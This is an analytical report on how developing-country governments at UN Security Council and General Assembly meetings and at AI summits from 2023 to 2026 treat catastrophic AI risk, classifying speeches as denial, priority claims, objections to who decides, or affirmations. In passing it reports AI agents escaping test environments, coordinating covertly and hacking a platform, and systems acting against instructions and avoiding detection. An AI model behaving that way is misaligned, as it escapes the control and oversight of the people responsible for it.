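# Do Developing Countries Reject Catastrophic AI Risk or Only Its Priority?

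## What the dispute is about and how to read a government statement

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes death or disruption on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or loss of control. Governments disagree about how much attention it deserves. At the United Nations, speakers from Africa, Asia and Latin America often say they are more concerned about biased systems, misinformation, tools that do not work in their languages, exploitative data work and their limited access to the technology. Such statements might express disbelief in catastrophic risk, a view that other problems matter more, or an objection to who would be in charge.

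Whether developing countries reject catastrophic AI risk or only its priority matters now because advocates of international control of AI are seeking support. In September 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A day earlier, Finland and Norway had launched an appeal about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It calls for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and consideration of whether the world needs a new institution. Twenty-two leaders backed the appeal at its launch, according to a Norwegian government figure cited in Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026).

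A government that thinks catastrophic AI risk is imaginary has no reason to join an agreement to reduce it. One that thinks the risk is real but less pressing than its own shortage of computing power might well join in exchange for computing power. A third might hold out only until it gets a seat on the drafting committee, and another briefing on dangerous models would not help persuade it.

### The risks

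Existential AI risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. If someone used AI to design a pathogen that killed ten million people, that would be catastrophic but not existential. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct or stop. Near-term harm is harm that AI already causes or is about to cause, such as bias, misinformation, language exclusion and labour exploitation.

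Diplomats use these words less precisely. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that shortly before the 2026 session, Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats". Inequality does not threaten human extinction, so "existential" there means roughly "very grave". A search for the word in UN speeches will return many sentences that have nothing to do with extinction.

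Contrasting "near-term" harms with catastrophic ones causes a different confusion, because it compares when a harm happens with how large it is. A catastrophe could also come soon, and small losses of control have already happened. The Center on International Cooperation reports that in July 2026, AI agents built by the American company OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. So a minister who talks about "the harms of today" may be including loss of control.

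### Which countries count as developing

The UN has no agreed definition of a developing country. A workable test is membership of the Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN. Seventy-seven states founded the group in 1964, and it kept the name as it grew. It now lists 134 members, roughly two thirds of the world's states. The test is useful because governments apply it to themselves and the bloc publishes joint texts.

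It sorts countries by diplomatic habit, though, not income. *Member States of the Group of 77*, an older list, includes Bahrain, Brunei and Chile, which the World Bank classes as high-income. The list also still includes Bosnia and Herzegovina, so it is not an exact guide to current membership. Mexico left the group in 1994 when it joined the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, but few people would say it stopped being a developing country that year.

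The bloc speaks as "the Group of 77 and China", and the older list counts China as a member. But according to Wikipedia's article *Group of 77*, China does not consider itself a member, though it supports the bloc and helps fund it. It makes sense to treat China separately on AI because it builds some of the most capable models in the world, and a complaint about a few powerful states controlling the technology means something different when China makes it than when Kenya does.

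Looser labels are more likely to mislead. Jahangir and Hendrix's round-up covers governments "outside the Western AI powers and China", including Japan and South Korea as well as Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. That grouping is fair for a round-up, but it does not support any generalisation about poor countries.

### How often governments now raise AI

Every September, leaders and ministers give speeches in the UN General Assembly's general debate. In 2026, AI came up in 128 of 194 statements, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Assembly's President, Khalilur Rahman. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reports that, by his count, more delegations discussed AI than climate change or human rights. According to the summary of his closing remarks in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes General Debate* (2026), Rahman said AI had moved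 from the margins of earlier debates to the centre of this one.

The starting figure of five looks about right. Digital Watch's *UNGA 77 in brief*, a long review of digital topics in the 2022 speeches, names only the Philippines and Rwanda in connection with AI. A year later, after the launch of ChatGPT, Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* counted 39 speeches that mentioned AI. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives two mentions for 2017. The curve is rough because different people produced these numbers, presumably by different rules, but the trend is clearly upward.

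The mix of speakers in the 2025 debate gives a rough minimum for how many of the 128 mentions came from developing countries. That debate also had 194 speakers, not all of them states: 189 member states, three observers, the Secretary-General and the Assembly's President (UN News, 2025). If 2026 was similar, only about 65 speakers came from outside the Group of 77. Even if all of them raised AI, about sixty mentions must have come from inside the bloc, and the true number is probably much higher.

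The count includes any mention of AI, so a president who promises AI for cassava farmers adds as much to it as one who warns of extinction.

### Six things a government can do in a statement

Faced with catastrophic AI risk, a government has six options when it speaks. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the government does | Invented example | Does it accept the risk as real? |
|---|---|---|
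| Rejects the risk outright | "Machines that escape their makers belong in the cinema, and we will not spend a cent on them." | No, or it thinks the risk too small to deserve a response |
| Charges others with alarmism | "Prophets of doom have frightened the world far beyond what the evidence supports." | It does not say |
| Makes a priority claim | "A system that cannot understand our languages is a more urgent problem for us than a rogue superintelligence." | It does not say |
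| Objects to who decides | "These systems could slip out of human hands, and a few companies have no right to choose the remedy for everyone." | Yes |
| Stays silent | "We call for affordable computing power and for training for our young engineers." | It does not say |
| Affirms the risk | "AI could cause a catastrophe that no border would stop, and we must prevent it together." | Yes |

Only the first of these is a denial. The priority claim is the one listeners most often mistake for a denial. "X matters more to us than Y" compares two weights. Suppose governments weigh each problem by how likely it is, how much damage it would do, and how much they could do about it. One government gives language exclusion a weight of 10 and AI catastrophe a weight of 4, while another gives them 10 and 0. Both can truthfully say that language exclusion matters more, so that statement alone doesn't show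 whether a government gives AI catastrophe any weight.

On subjects other than AI, readers usually understand that a government can call one problem the greatest without denying that others exist. In the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), foreign ministers reaffirmed that eradicating poverty "remains the greatest global challenge". Two paragraphs later, they also said there can be no sustainable development without peace.

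Still, it is understandable to hear a rejection of the risk in a priority claim, even though the words don't state one. People do use comparisons to dismiss things, and "my ministers lose sleep over power cuts, not killer robots" sounds dismissive. It is best to record such a statement only as a priority claim, then look for a second text in which the same government had to address the risk directly. If the government affirms the risk there, that settles the matter, but if it never does, the suspicion that it rejects the risk is reasonable but unconfirmed.

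A charge of alarmism is also a comparison between what other people fear and what the speaker thinks they should fear. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% can sincerely call someone who puts it at 50% alarmist, yet even a 2% chance of mass death would justify a great deal of international law. Or the speaker may accept the estimate but dislike the policies that frightened people adopt.

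A speaker who says "Every state must have a voice in the rules for AI" has taken no position on catastrophic risk, so the statement counts as silence. It counts as an objection to who would control the response to that risk only if the speaker has accepted that the risk exists. A single speech can also combine several of the six. For example, a minister might affirm the risk, rank it below hunger and complain about the drafting committee.

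Existing classifications do not make these distinctions. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) sorts 35 speeches, press releases and public statements by African governments and the African Union into three postures. "Development Champions" present AI as a source of growth and give limited attention to risk, "Governance Advocates" stress ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers" do a good deal of both. These categories are useful for describing general attitudes across the continent, but a Development Champion could deny catastrophic risk, rank it below other priorities or simply not mention it, and this report needs to tell those cases apart.

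### What each kind of document can show

A leader's speech in the general debate is the least constrained of the documents. Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017), in *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data*, collected 7,314 of these speeches from 1970 to 2014. They point out that UN decisions do not depend on the speeches, so governments feel less pressure from donors and allies than when they vote. A Finnish diplomat described the debate to them as "the one place where states can speak their mind". *Disunited Nations* (2018) gives the example of the controversy over the Turkish invasion of Cyprus, where the disagreement is more obvious in the speeches than in the votes.

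Governments are not always candid, even when they can speak freely. Barack Obama was harsh about Iran in his 2012 UN speech and conciliatory in 2013, and Baturo and colleagues connect the change to secret talks between the two countries. *Words to unite nations* (2024), which presents an enlarged collection of over 10,000 speeches, observes that speakers also try to persuade each other. Speeches best show a government's priorities. The average speech in the earlier collection has 123 sentences to cover war, debt, climate and everything else, so the space each subject gets indicates how much the government cares about it. A speech is a poorer guide to what the government believes about a subject that gets half a sentence.

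In the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for peace and security, the country that convenes a meeting picks the topic, and the topic affects what a speaker's omission means. France convened a meeting on frontier AI on 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Ministers who spoke there knew that these risks were the topic. The Council's first formal meeting on AI, in July 2023, had the much broader title "Opportunities and Risks for International Peace and Security", so a speaker who didn't mention loss of control there was leaving out one of many possible subjects.

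Members of the UN Security Council disagree about whether it should discuss AI, and some would prefer to use the General Assembly and specialised forums, as Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. Five permanent members can veto the Council's resolutions, while no state has a veto in the Assembly. So a minister who plays down AI as a security threat may be arguing about which body should discuss it.

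Bloc statements are harder to use. A chair (Uruguay in 2026) speaks for the whole Group of 77, which describes its purpose as promoting its members' "collective economic interests". Such a body would probably issue a joint text about money and technology whatever its members privately thought about runaway AI. Novoselova and Baumann (2026) add that the bloc's internal processes hinder the dialogue it should make possible.

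A single government can keep a sentence out of any text that needs everyone's agreement. If each of 134 governments independently had a 1% chance of blocking a sentence about AI catastrophe, the sentence would survive with probability 0.99 to the power of 134, or about 26%. It would be dropped about three times in four, even though nearly every government accepted it. Real governments do not act independently, but the direction of the effect is the same. A warning in a consensus text is therefore decent evidence that every participating government could accept it, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence about any particular government's view.

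General Assembly resolutions are also limited as evidence of governments' views on catastrophic risk, because they often have a narrow purpose. One adopted in August 2025 sets the terms for a forty-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. Another, from December 2024, deals with AI in the military domain. We shouldn't expect either to include a position on the risk of human extinction.

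Signed declarations, such as the one from the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in Britain, tie named governments to specific wording. A government that dislikes the wording can decline to sign, so its signature is better evidence of its position than a chair's speech on its behalf. A missing signature is ambiguous, because the host may not have invited the country. Signing also commits a government to little. Of the 103 AI documents since 2020 in the register of the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* (2026), five are legally binding.

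### When silence is evidence

A government's silence about AI catastrophe is useful evidence only if a government that took the risk seriously would probably have spoken up on that occasion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of worried governments leave the subject out of their general debate speeches for lack of room, and that 95% of unworried governments leave it out too. A reader who starts at even odds and finds no mention should raise the probability that the government is unworried from 50% to only about 58%, which is weak evidence. Now suppose the Security Council meets on loss of control, and only 20% of worried governments avoid the subject, compared with 80% of unworried ones. A reader who starts at even odds should then raise that probability to 80% if a government doesn't mention it.

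*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* uses only occasions on which AI was the central topic, so it is more reliable than a search of general debate speeches would be. However, it measures how governments present AI in public, which it explicitly distinguishes from what they implement. The 66 statements of September 2026 that did not raise AI show only that the speakers talked about other things. Counting them as rejections of catastrophic risk would also mean counting them as rejections of AI's benefits.

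The speaker's earlier record also matters. If a government signed a warning about catastrophic harm in 2023 and then devoted its September 2026 speech to debt relief, the speech shows its priorities at that time, but the government is still a signatory to the warning.

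## Developing countries in the Security Council's AI meetings, 2023 to 2026

The Security Council held four formal meetings on AI between July 2023 and September 2026, and AI took up much of a fifth, on technology and conflict, in November 2026. Britain called the first and the United States the second, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), and South Korea, France and Latvia called the others. Developing countries called none of the five, so each time they were responding to a question that another country had set.

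| Meeting | Convened by | Developing countries on the Council |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Britain | Brazil, Ecuador, Gabon, Ghana, Mozambique, United Arab Emirates |
| December 2024 | United States | Algeria, Ecuador, Guyana, Mozambique, Sierra Leone |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Algeria, Guyana, Pakistan, Panama, Sierra Leone, Somalia |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Bahrain, Colombia, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama, Somalia |
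| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | The same seven |

Elected members serve for two years, and none of the seven developing countries on the Council in September 2026 had a seat in 2023 or 2024. It is therefore risky to treat differences between the first and fourth meetings as changes of view. If the later speeches sound more worried, that may only be because newer members such as Pakistan are more worried than earlier ones such as Ghana.

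The UN's own material may also misreport the exact words of these speeches. Its press summaries are labelled "not an official record", and its online transcripts come from speech-recognition software. The United Nations transcript for December 2024 lists Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as "Jan Laakmann". The 2025 debate has both a press summary, United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, and a transcript, United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). In the summary, Sierra Leone's foreign minister blames "novel technology" for carrying Africans into slavery, but in the transcript he blames naval technology, which makes far more sense.

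### The meetings of 2023 and 2024

The United Nations summary of the July 2023 meeting describes a discussion about the "duality of risk and reward". Its headline featured a warning by António Guterres, the Secretary-General, that AI could be a defining moment for hate speech and disinformation. Guterres also noted that printed books took more than fifty years to spread across Europe, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A diplomat skimming the summary could easily have concluded that the Council's main worry about AI was the rapid spread of disinformation online.

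That December the United Arab Emirates, then an elected member, and Albania hosted an informal meeting of Council members on AI, hate speech and disinformation, according to Security Council Report. This was a rare case in which a developing country helped choose the subject, and the subject was a near-term harm. The choice is some evidence of what the Emirati government wanted the Council to discuss, but hardly any evidence of whether it thought a catastrophe was possible.

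The United States invited LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, to brief the December 2024 meeting. LeCun had long argued in public that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overblown. The choice of briefers affects what a minister is expected to respond to. A government with no settled view on loss of control had little reason to form one for a meeting with LeCun on the programme, more reason in September 2025, and much more in September 2026.

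### Control of weapons and control of AI

Speakers in the Council often talk about "human control", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. A speaker is warning about weapons or misuse if the harm would happen even when an AI system did exactly what its operators wanted. For example, a drone that picks its own targets can work as intended and still kill the wrong people, or kill the people its army wanted dead. The problem is different when AI agents break out of a test environment and hack a company, because nobody asked them to do that.

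Meeting one of the two demands would not meet the other. A rule that a person must approve every lethal strike would prohibit the obedient drone, but it would not apply to a commercial AI system that copied itself onto foreign servers. Requiring AI companies to prove that they can shut their models down would address the copying, but the drone would still be allowed.

Warnings about AI in nuclear command are hard to classify. If an AI system misread radar data and reported incoming missiles to a general, millions of people could die. The definition of catastrophic AI risk includes accidents, so a government that warns of this one has affirmed catastrophic AI risk. But it hasn't said anything about loss of control, and it could support keeping AI away from launch decisions while having no interest in rules for frontier AI.

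Speakers used the word "control" in several other senses in September 2025. Yemen's vice-president, Aidarous al-Zubaidi, feared that if the technology reached terrorists there would be an escalation "that we might not be able to control". He was describing a loss of control over a war. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, did speak of AI escaping human control, but the consequences he listed were disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks, which are mostly things people do with AI. Even the opening of the UN's press summary uses the phrase "existential threat to humanity" about misuse and weaponisation, "especially in the military sphere".

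### September 2025: six members, none of them dismissive

Lee chaired the debate on 24 September 2025. It was South Korea's main event as Council president that month, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to the UN's description of the debate, the hosts asked states how to gain the most from AI while limiting its risks to peace and security, and invited them to describe their approach to military AI. States could raise loss of control as a risk to peace and security, but the hosts had not specifically asked about it.

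Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the Council in a briefing that scientists still do not know how to build AI that will always follow instructions. Bengio named concentration of power, malicious use and the loss of human control as three dangers. Bengio warned that if AI went beyond human abilities without scientific guarantees of safety, it could come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", and that governments should plan for this even if its probability was small. Yejin Choi of Stanford then argued for wider access, saying that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models and that these models work worse in many languages other than English. Choi said researchers should look for smaller systems that more countries could afford.

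Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, named three "core priorities": global standards on bias and privacy, fair access to AI so that Africa avoids "digital colonialism", and monitoring of misuse such as autonomous weapons, disinformation and interference in peace processes. He also said that AI brings "profound risk, as experts presented here". Taken literally, that endorses every expert's account, including Bengio's, but it is too general to count as a position on loss of control, so Somalia is classified as silent.

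Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, wanted humans to make every decision to use lethal force and new weapons to be kept away from armed groups. Much of his speech was about Africa's position. He said Africa refuses to be a "lab rat" for AI, above all in military matters. The continent's internet coverage is 38%, against a world average of more than 68%, and it has 18% of the world's people but 1% of the world's capacity to store and process data. Attaf said only ten of the African Union's 55 members have adopted the necessary technology regulations.

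Attaf also said that "the main priority" should be investment in digital infrastructure, along with skills and legislation. He was ranking remedies for Africa's digital lag, so his statement falls just short of a claim about the priority of AI catastrophe. Algeria did not say where it would rank AI catastrophe.

Guyana's foreign minister, Hugh Hilton Todd, listed the exploitation of weapons of mass destruction among the possible misuses of AI, along with cyber warfare and invasions of privacy. Todd also worried about armed groups getting cheap autonomous weapons and about AI helping those who evade sanctions. Most of the speech was more hopeful, and Todd suggested using AI in peacekeeping and to track ceasefire violations. Guyana therefore affirmed one route to catastrophe in passing and did not mention loss of control.

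The angriest of the six speeches came from Sierra Leone. Its foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, said Africa had suffered "in the wake of every critical invention", citing slave ships and gunpowder, and called the subject "quite visceral" for Africans. He warned about AI in autonomous weapons and in nuclear command without enough human involvement, and called for global governance to limit the harm from a few countries and companies "wielding such immense power over the rest of the world". The speech affirmed that AI poses a catastrophic risk, through nuclear weapons, and also objected to who decides. Kabba also gave a historical reason to fear a powerful new technology, since on his account Africans have already lived through several catastrophes that other people's inventions made possible.

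Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha Vásquez, came closest to raising Bengio's concern. He said that companies building large models could not go on escaping public scrutiny, asked for independent audits of AI systems, and insisted that AI must "never be above human beings". Panama's proposed framework applied "effective human control" to AI in general, not only to weapons. A government afraid of runaway AI would want most of these measures, but so would one worried about biased credit scoring. The dangers Martínez-Acha named were exclusion, inequality, conflict, disinformation and extremist recruitment, so on the strict reading Panama was silent on Bengio's concern.

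Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, spoke a few months after the country's military exchange with India. He said the conflict was the first time one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and fast cruise missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, against another. He argued that AI makes it easier to start wars and leaves less time for diplomacy to stop them. *At United Nations, Pakistan pushes for UN Charter‘s oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, from Pakistan's state news agency APP, reports that Asif also said AI must not become a "technological monopoly" and called for a ban on applications without meaningful human control. The proposed ban most naturally refers to weapons, since the speech was about missiles and crises, but escalation between nuclear powers is still a route to catastrophe.

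Three of the six affirmed some catastrophic risk from AI, in each case through weapons. None of the six raised the danger of AI systems acting against human intentions, ranked it below other problems, or denied that it was real.

Six speakers left out loss of control after Bengio had raised it, but this is weak evidence that they doubted the risk. Speakers usually bring a written text to such debates, and the stated themes pointed them towards military AI. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, spoke of superintelligence "on the horizon" and then warned about chemical and biological weapons, miscalculation and escalation. The Greek prime minister spoke about disinformation, cyberattacks and a lower threshold for conflict. António Costa, for the European Union, called autonomous weapons the most dangerous development. None of these three mentioned loss of control either. If Somalia's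 omission showed disbelief, Britain's would too, even though Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit on AI safety less than two years before.

One member, the United States, did dismiss the idea. Its representative told the Council that fixations on "so-called 'existential risks'", social equity and "climate catastrophism" were dangers to progress. This is at least a charge of alarmism, and "so-called" brings it closer to outright rejection. The United States also rejected centralised international control of AI.

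### Guatemala's red lines

The 2025 meeting was an open debate, which meant that states without a seat could speak. United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a transcript of the resumed session, has the most specific warning about uncontrolled AI from a developing country at any of these meetings whose text allows a close comparison. Guatemala's foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez Alvarado, suggested that the Council consider "red lines" for AI development that threatens peace and security. Martínez gave three examples:

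- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same
- autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to new machines without human help
- assistance in creating weapons of mass destruction.

The last of these is misuse. The other two concern AI that people could not reliably correct or stop, and a government with no interest in that possibility would be unlikely to raise them. Guatemala was probably picking up an idea already in circulation, since Bengio had told the same debate that more than 200 experts had called earlier that week for international red lines. Diplomats often borrow ideas, so this does not make Guatemala's position less real, and the delegations from London, Athens and Brussels could have borrowed the same idea.

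Martínez also used the phrase "loss of control" earlier in the speech, but about the growing use of new technology in weapons. A search for the phrase would find that passage and miss the later one about runaway AI.

Other speakers without a Council seat combined the subjects differently. Singapore, a rich country that belongs to the Group of 77, worried that deterrence assumes a human opponent with "an instinctive value for life", and that an AI incident could set off a conflict by mistake. The Philippines concentrated on propaganda and the risk of an arms race. Maxim Ryzhenkov, the foreign minister of Belarus, which is not in the Group of 77, quoted his president's view that AI able to teach itself could doom humankind if it got out of control. He said in the same speech that the West was drawing a "silicon curtain" to shut out most of the world.

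### September 2026: a meeting about losing control

As Council president in September 2026, France convened a meeting titled "Artificial Intelligence and International Security" on the 23rd, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. The meeting was separate from the General Assembly's general debate, but the two are easy to confuse because the debate was going on in the same building. A photo caption in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), for example, places the Council meeting "at the 81st session" of the Assembly.

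In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environments and hacked the platform Hugging Face. Two months later, France invited the heads of both companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, along with Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic and Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. According to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), all four said that the speed of AI development was creating risks and regulatory problems.

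Their warnings were blunter than those of 2025, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) shows. Bengio said that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection, and he named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats. Amodei warned of both biological weapons and the possibility that AI would advance faster than its developers could control it. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio also wanted governments to license frontier AI.

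The permanent members mostly argued about how fast AI should advance and who should control it. Barrot said AI capabilities should grow only as fast as people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, answered that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control what AI does, but wanted each state to set its own controls. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) describes the remaining split as between the United States, which rejects international controls, and China, which calls for shared governance.

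This raised two questions for every elected member: whether anyone should slow frontier AI down, and who would have the authority to do it.

### Pakistan's statement

Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, answered both. The fullest account is Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

Dar said the "foremost priority" was to keep human judgement and control at every stage of designing, developing and integrating AI. He said humans must remain in charge of how AI systems are structured and must limit the speed and nature of their future capabilities. This covers the making of AI itself, so it goes far beyond requiring a soldier to approve each strike. A limit on "future capabilities" makes sense only if some capabilities would be too dangerous to have. Pakistan also raised misinformation, fake news and cyberattacks,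 but it put human control first, which reverses the ranking people usually attribute to developing countries.

According to Geo, Dar then objected, warning against a new kind of gatekeeping in the name of pacing frontier AI. He argued that if a few set the pace and restrict everyone else, existing inequalities will grow and a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion. Barrot had just spoken in favour of matching AI's pace to human control, and Bengio had asked for licences, whose fairness depends on the body that issues them.

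Dar accepted a limit on the speed of AI in principle, but Pakistan opposed a limit that a few governments or companies choose and that binds others more tightly than it binds them. Dar asked for these questions to be settled in open forums under the UN, with every state taking part.

Dar said in the speech that "the risks of uncontrolled AI would be borne by all" and that decisions on managing those risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". He accepted the risk, and his objection was about who decides how to manage it.

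The first half also supports the second. Pakistan builds no frontier models, so its claim to a say over them rests on the possibility that their failures could reach Pakistan. If uncontrolled AI were not a real danger, or were a danger only to California, a few companies and governments could reasonably be left to deal with it. Dar could not withdraw the premise without losing the argument for giving Pakistan a say. This gives Pakistan a motive to affirm the risk whether or not it believes in it, and a speech can't settle which is true. Either way, Pakistan has an interest in people taking the danger seriously.

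The passage about limiting future capabilities and the subject of the meeting make it less likely that Dar used "uncontrolled" to mean only "unregulated". Read alone, the sentence could mean just that AI without laws is bad for everyone. Dar also asked for practical measures to manage the risks of "military and foundational AI systems", which again covers more than weapons.

Dar also praised the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative of which Pakistan is a founding member. Support for a body started by a single major AI power fits less easily with the speech's demand for universal forums under the UN. The speech is compatible with two explanations: Pakistan may object to small groups mainly when it is outside them, or it may expect the new organisation to be open to everyone.

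Pakistani news outlets emphasized different parts of Dar's speech in their headlines. Geo's led with human control, The Express Tribune's was *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026), and Radio Pakistan's was *DPM reaffirms Pakistan’s commitment to international cooperation on AI* (2026). All three are defensible, but someone who collected only the Tribune's would classify Pakistan under near-term harm and count it as another developing country with concerns other than catastrophic risk.

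Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Panama and Somalia held the other developing-country seats. The only governments that 尚 and 谭 quote in their coverage are the five permanent members. Ministers from the other six may have spoken without being quoted, so their positions should be listed as unclassified rather than silent. It would be equally wrong to assume that they agreed with Pakistan.

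### Back to weapons in November

Two months later, Latvia held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change, and the discussion moved back towards warfare. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) introduced the debate with AI-assisted targeting, drones and disinformation. Secretary-General Guterres still asked for common baselines for frontier AI. But when he used the word "catastrophe", he was referring to connecting AI to nuclear command systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

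In Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026), Pakistan's ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, says that decisions on nuclear weapons must stay with humans and that no one may ever use AI to target nuclear command systems. He also calls for "measures of restraint and confidence-building" against miscalculation and compressed decision-making. Dar had said practically the same in September, and both men asked for inclusive forums with universal participation under the UN.

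Those repeated lines are evidently standing policy. The passages on uncontrolled AI and on pacing do not reappear in Geo's account of the November meeting, so Pakistan probably wrote them for the French meeting because that was its subject. Pakistan addresses loss of control when a host asks about it, but talks about nuclear weapons when a host asks about war.

The table lists the positions from September 2025 onwards. In it, nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction count as catastrophic risks, but autonomous weapons alone do not.

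| Country | Meeting | Weapons and misuse | AI escaping human control | Position on catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | September 2025 | Lethal force, armed groups | Not mentioned | Silence |
| Guyana | September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks | Not mentioned | Affirms, through misuse |
| Pakistan | September 2025 | War between nuclear powers | Not mentioned | Affirms, through escalation |
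| Panama | September 2025 | Autonomous weapons, disinformation | Hinted at | Silence |
| Sierra Leone | September 2025 | Nuclear command, autonomous weapons | Not mentioned | Affirms, and objects to who decides |
| Somalia | September 2025 | Autonomous weapons, disinformation | Not mentioned | Silence |
| Guatemala (no seat) | September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction | Self-improvement, self-replication | Affirms |
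| Singapore (no seat) | September 2025 | Nuclear deterrence, accidents | Not mentioned | Affirms, through escalation |
| Pakistan | September 2026 | Arms race, miscalculation, cyberattacks | Limits on future capabilities | Affirms, and objects to who decides |
| Bahrain, Colombia, DR Congo, Liberia, Panama, Somalia | September 2026 | Unclassified | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| Pakistan | November 2026 | Nuclear command, arms race | Not reported | Affirms, through escalation |

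### Did positions move?

Because Council seats turn over, Pakistan provides the best test. Between September 2025 and September 2026, its statements shifted from missiles and crisis escalation to limits on what AI systems may become, and it added a warning about uncontrolled AI. Its earlier complaint about power hardly changed. Pakistan said in 2025 that AI must not become a "technological monopoly" and in 2026 that it must not become a monopoly of a few actors.

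The cause of the addition is less certain. The breakout of July 2026 may have persuaded officials in Islamabad that loss of control was a practical problem, or France may simply have asked a question that South Korea had not. If the incident had changed the government's general outlook, we might expect some trace of it in November, but Geo's report has none. This favours the second explanation only slightly, because a news report of one ambassador's speech can leave out a lot. Either way, Pakistan's silence in 2025 was a poor guide to what it would say when asked.

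The same caution applies to Panama and Somalia, whose 2025 speeches predate the breakout. Panama, Somalia and Pakistan leave the Council at the end of 2026. Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia stay until the end of 2027.

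## Declarations on catastrophic AI harm that developing countries signed, from Bletchley in 2023 to 2026

Developing countries have also signed joint declarations on AI outside the UN, at a series of summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in May 2024, France the third in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Governments agreed a declaration at each summit. The declarations show fairly clearly when the warnings about severe harm stopped, but it is harder to tell who wanted them to stop.

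### Bletchley

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments accepted that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attributed the danger to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is diplomatic language for loss of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and did not mention extinction. Silicon UK reported in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) that the countries had agreed AI posed "a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity", which slightly overstates the declaration because the governments did not call the risk existential.

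The official page for the Bletchley Declaration lists 28 countries and the European Union. Eleven of the 28 belong to the Group of 77: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. China also took part. These eleven are only about 8% of the group's members, but they have more than two billion people, most of them in India. The other 123 members did not attend, so the declaration is not evidence of their views.

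The governments at Bletchley also addressed the problems that developing countries supposedly care about instead of catastrophic risk. They listed fairness, bias, privacy, data protection and deceptive content, called all of these issues "critically important", and affirmed the urgency of addressing them. They welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity. They called a better understanding of the risks from frontier models "especially urgent", which, taken literally, ranks catastrophic risk slightly ahead of bias. One adverb is weak evidence of a ranking, but at least eleven developing countries accepted both concerns in the same two-page text and evidently saw no contradiction.

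Attending the summit and agreeing to the declaration were practically the same act. The page lists the countries as "represented", and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the "countries attending agreed" to the declaration. A government that found the subject silly could have stayed at home, but it would have missed a meeting with the United States, China and the leading AI companies. A government that wanted to attend had little reason to object to one sentence.

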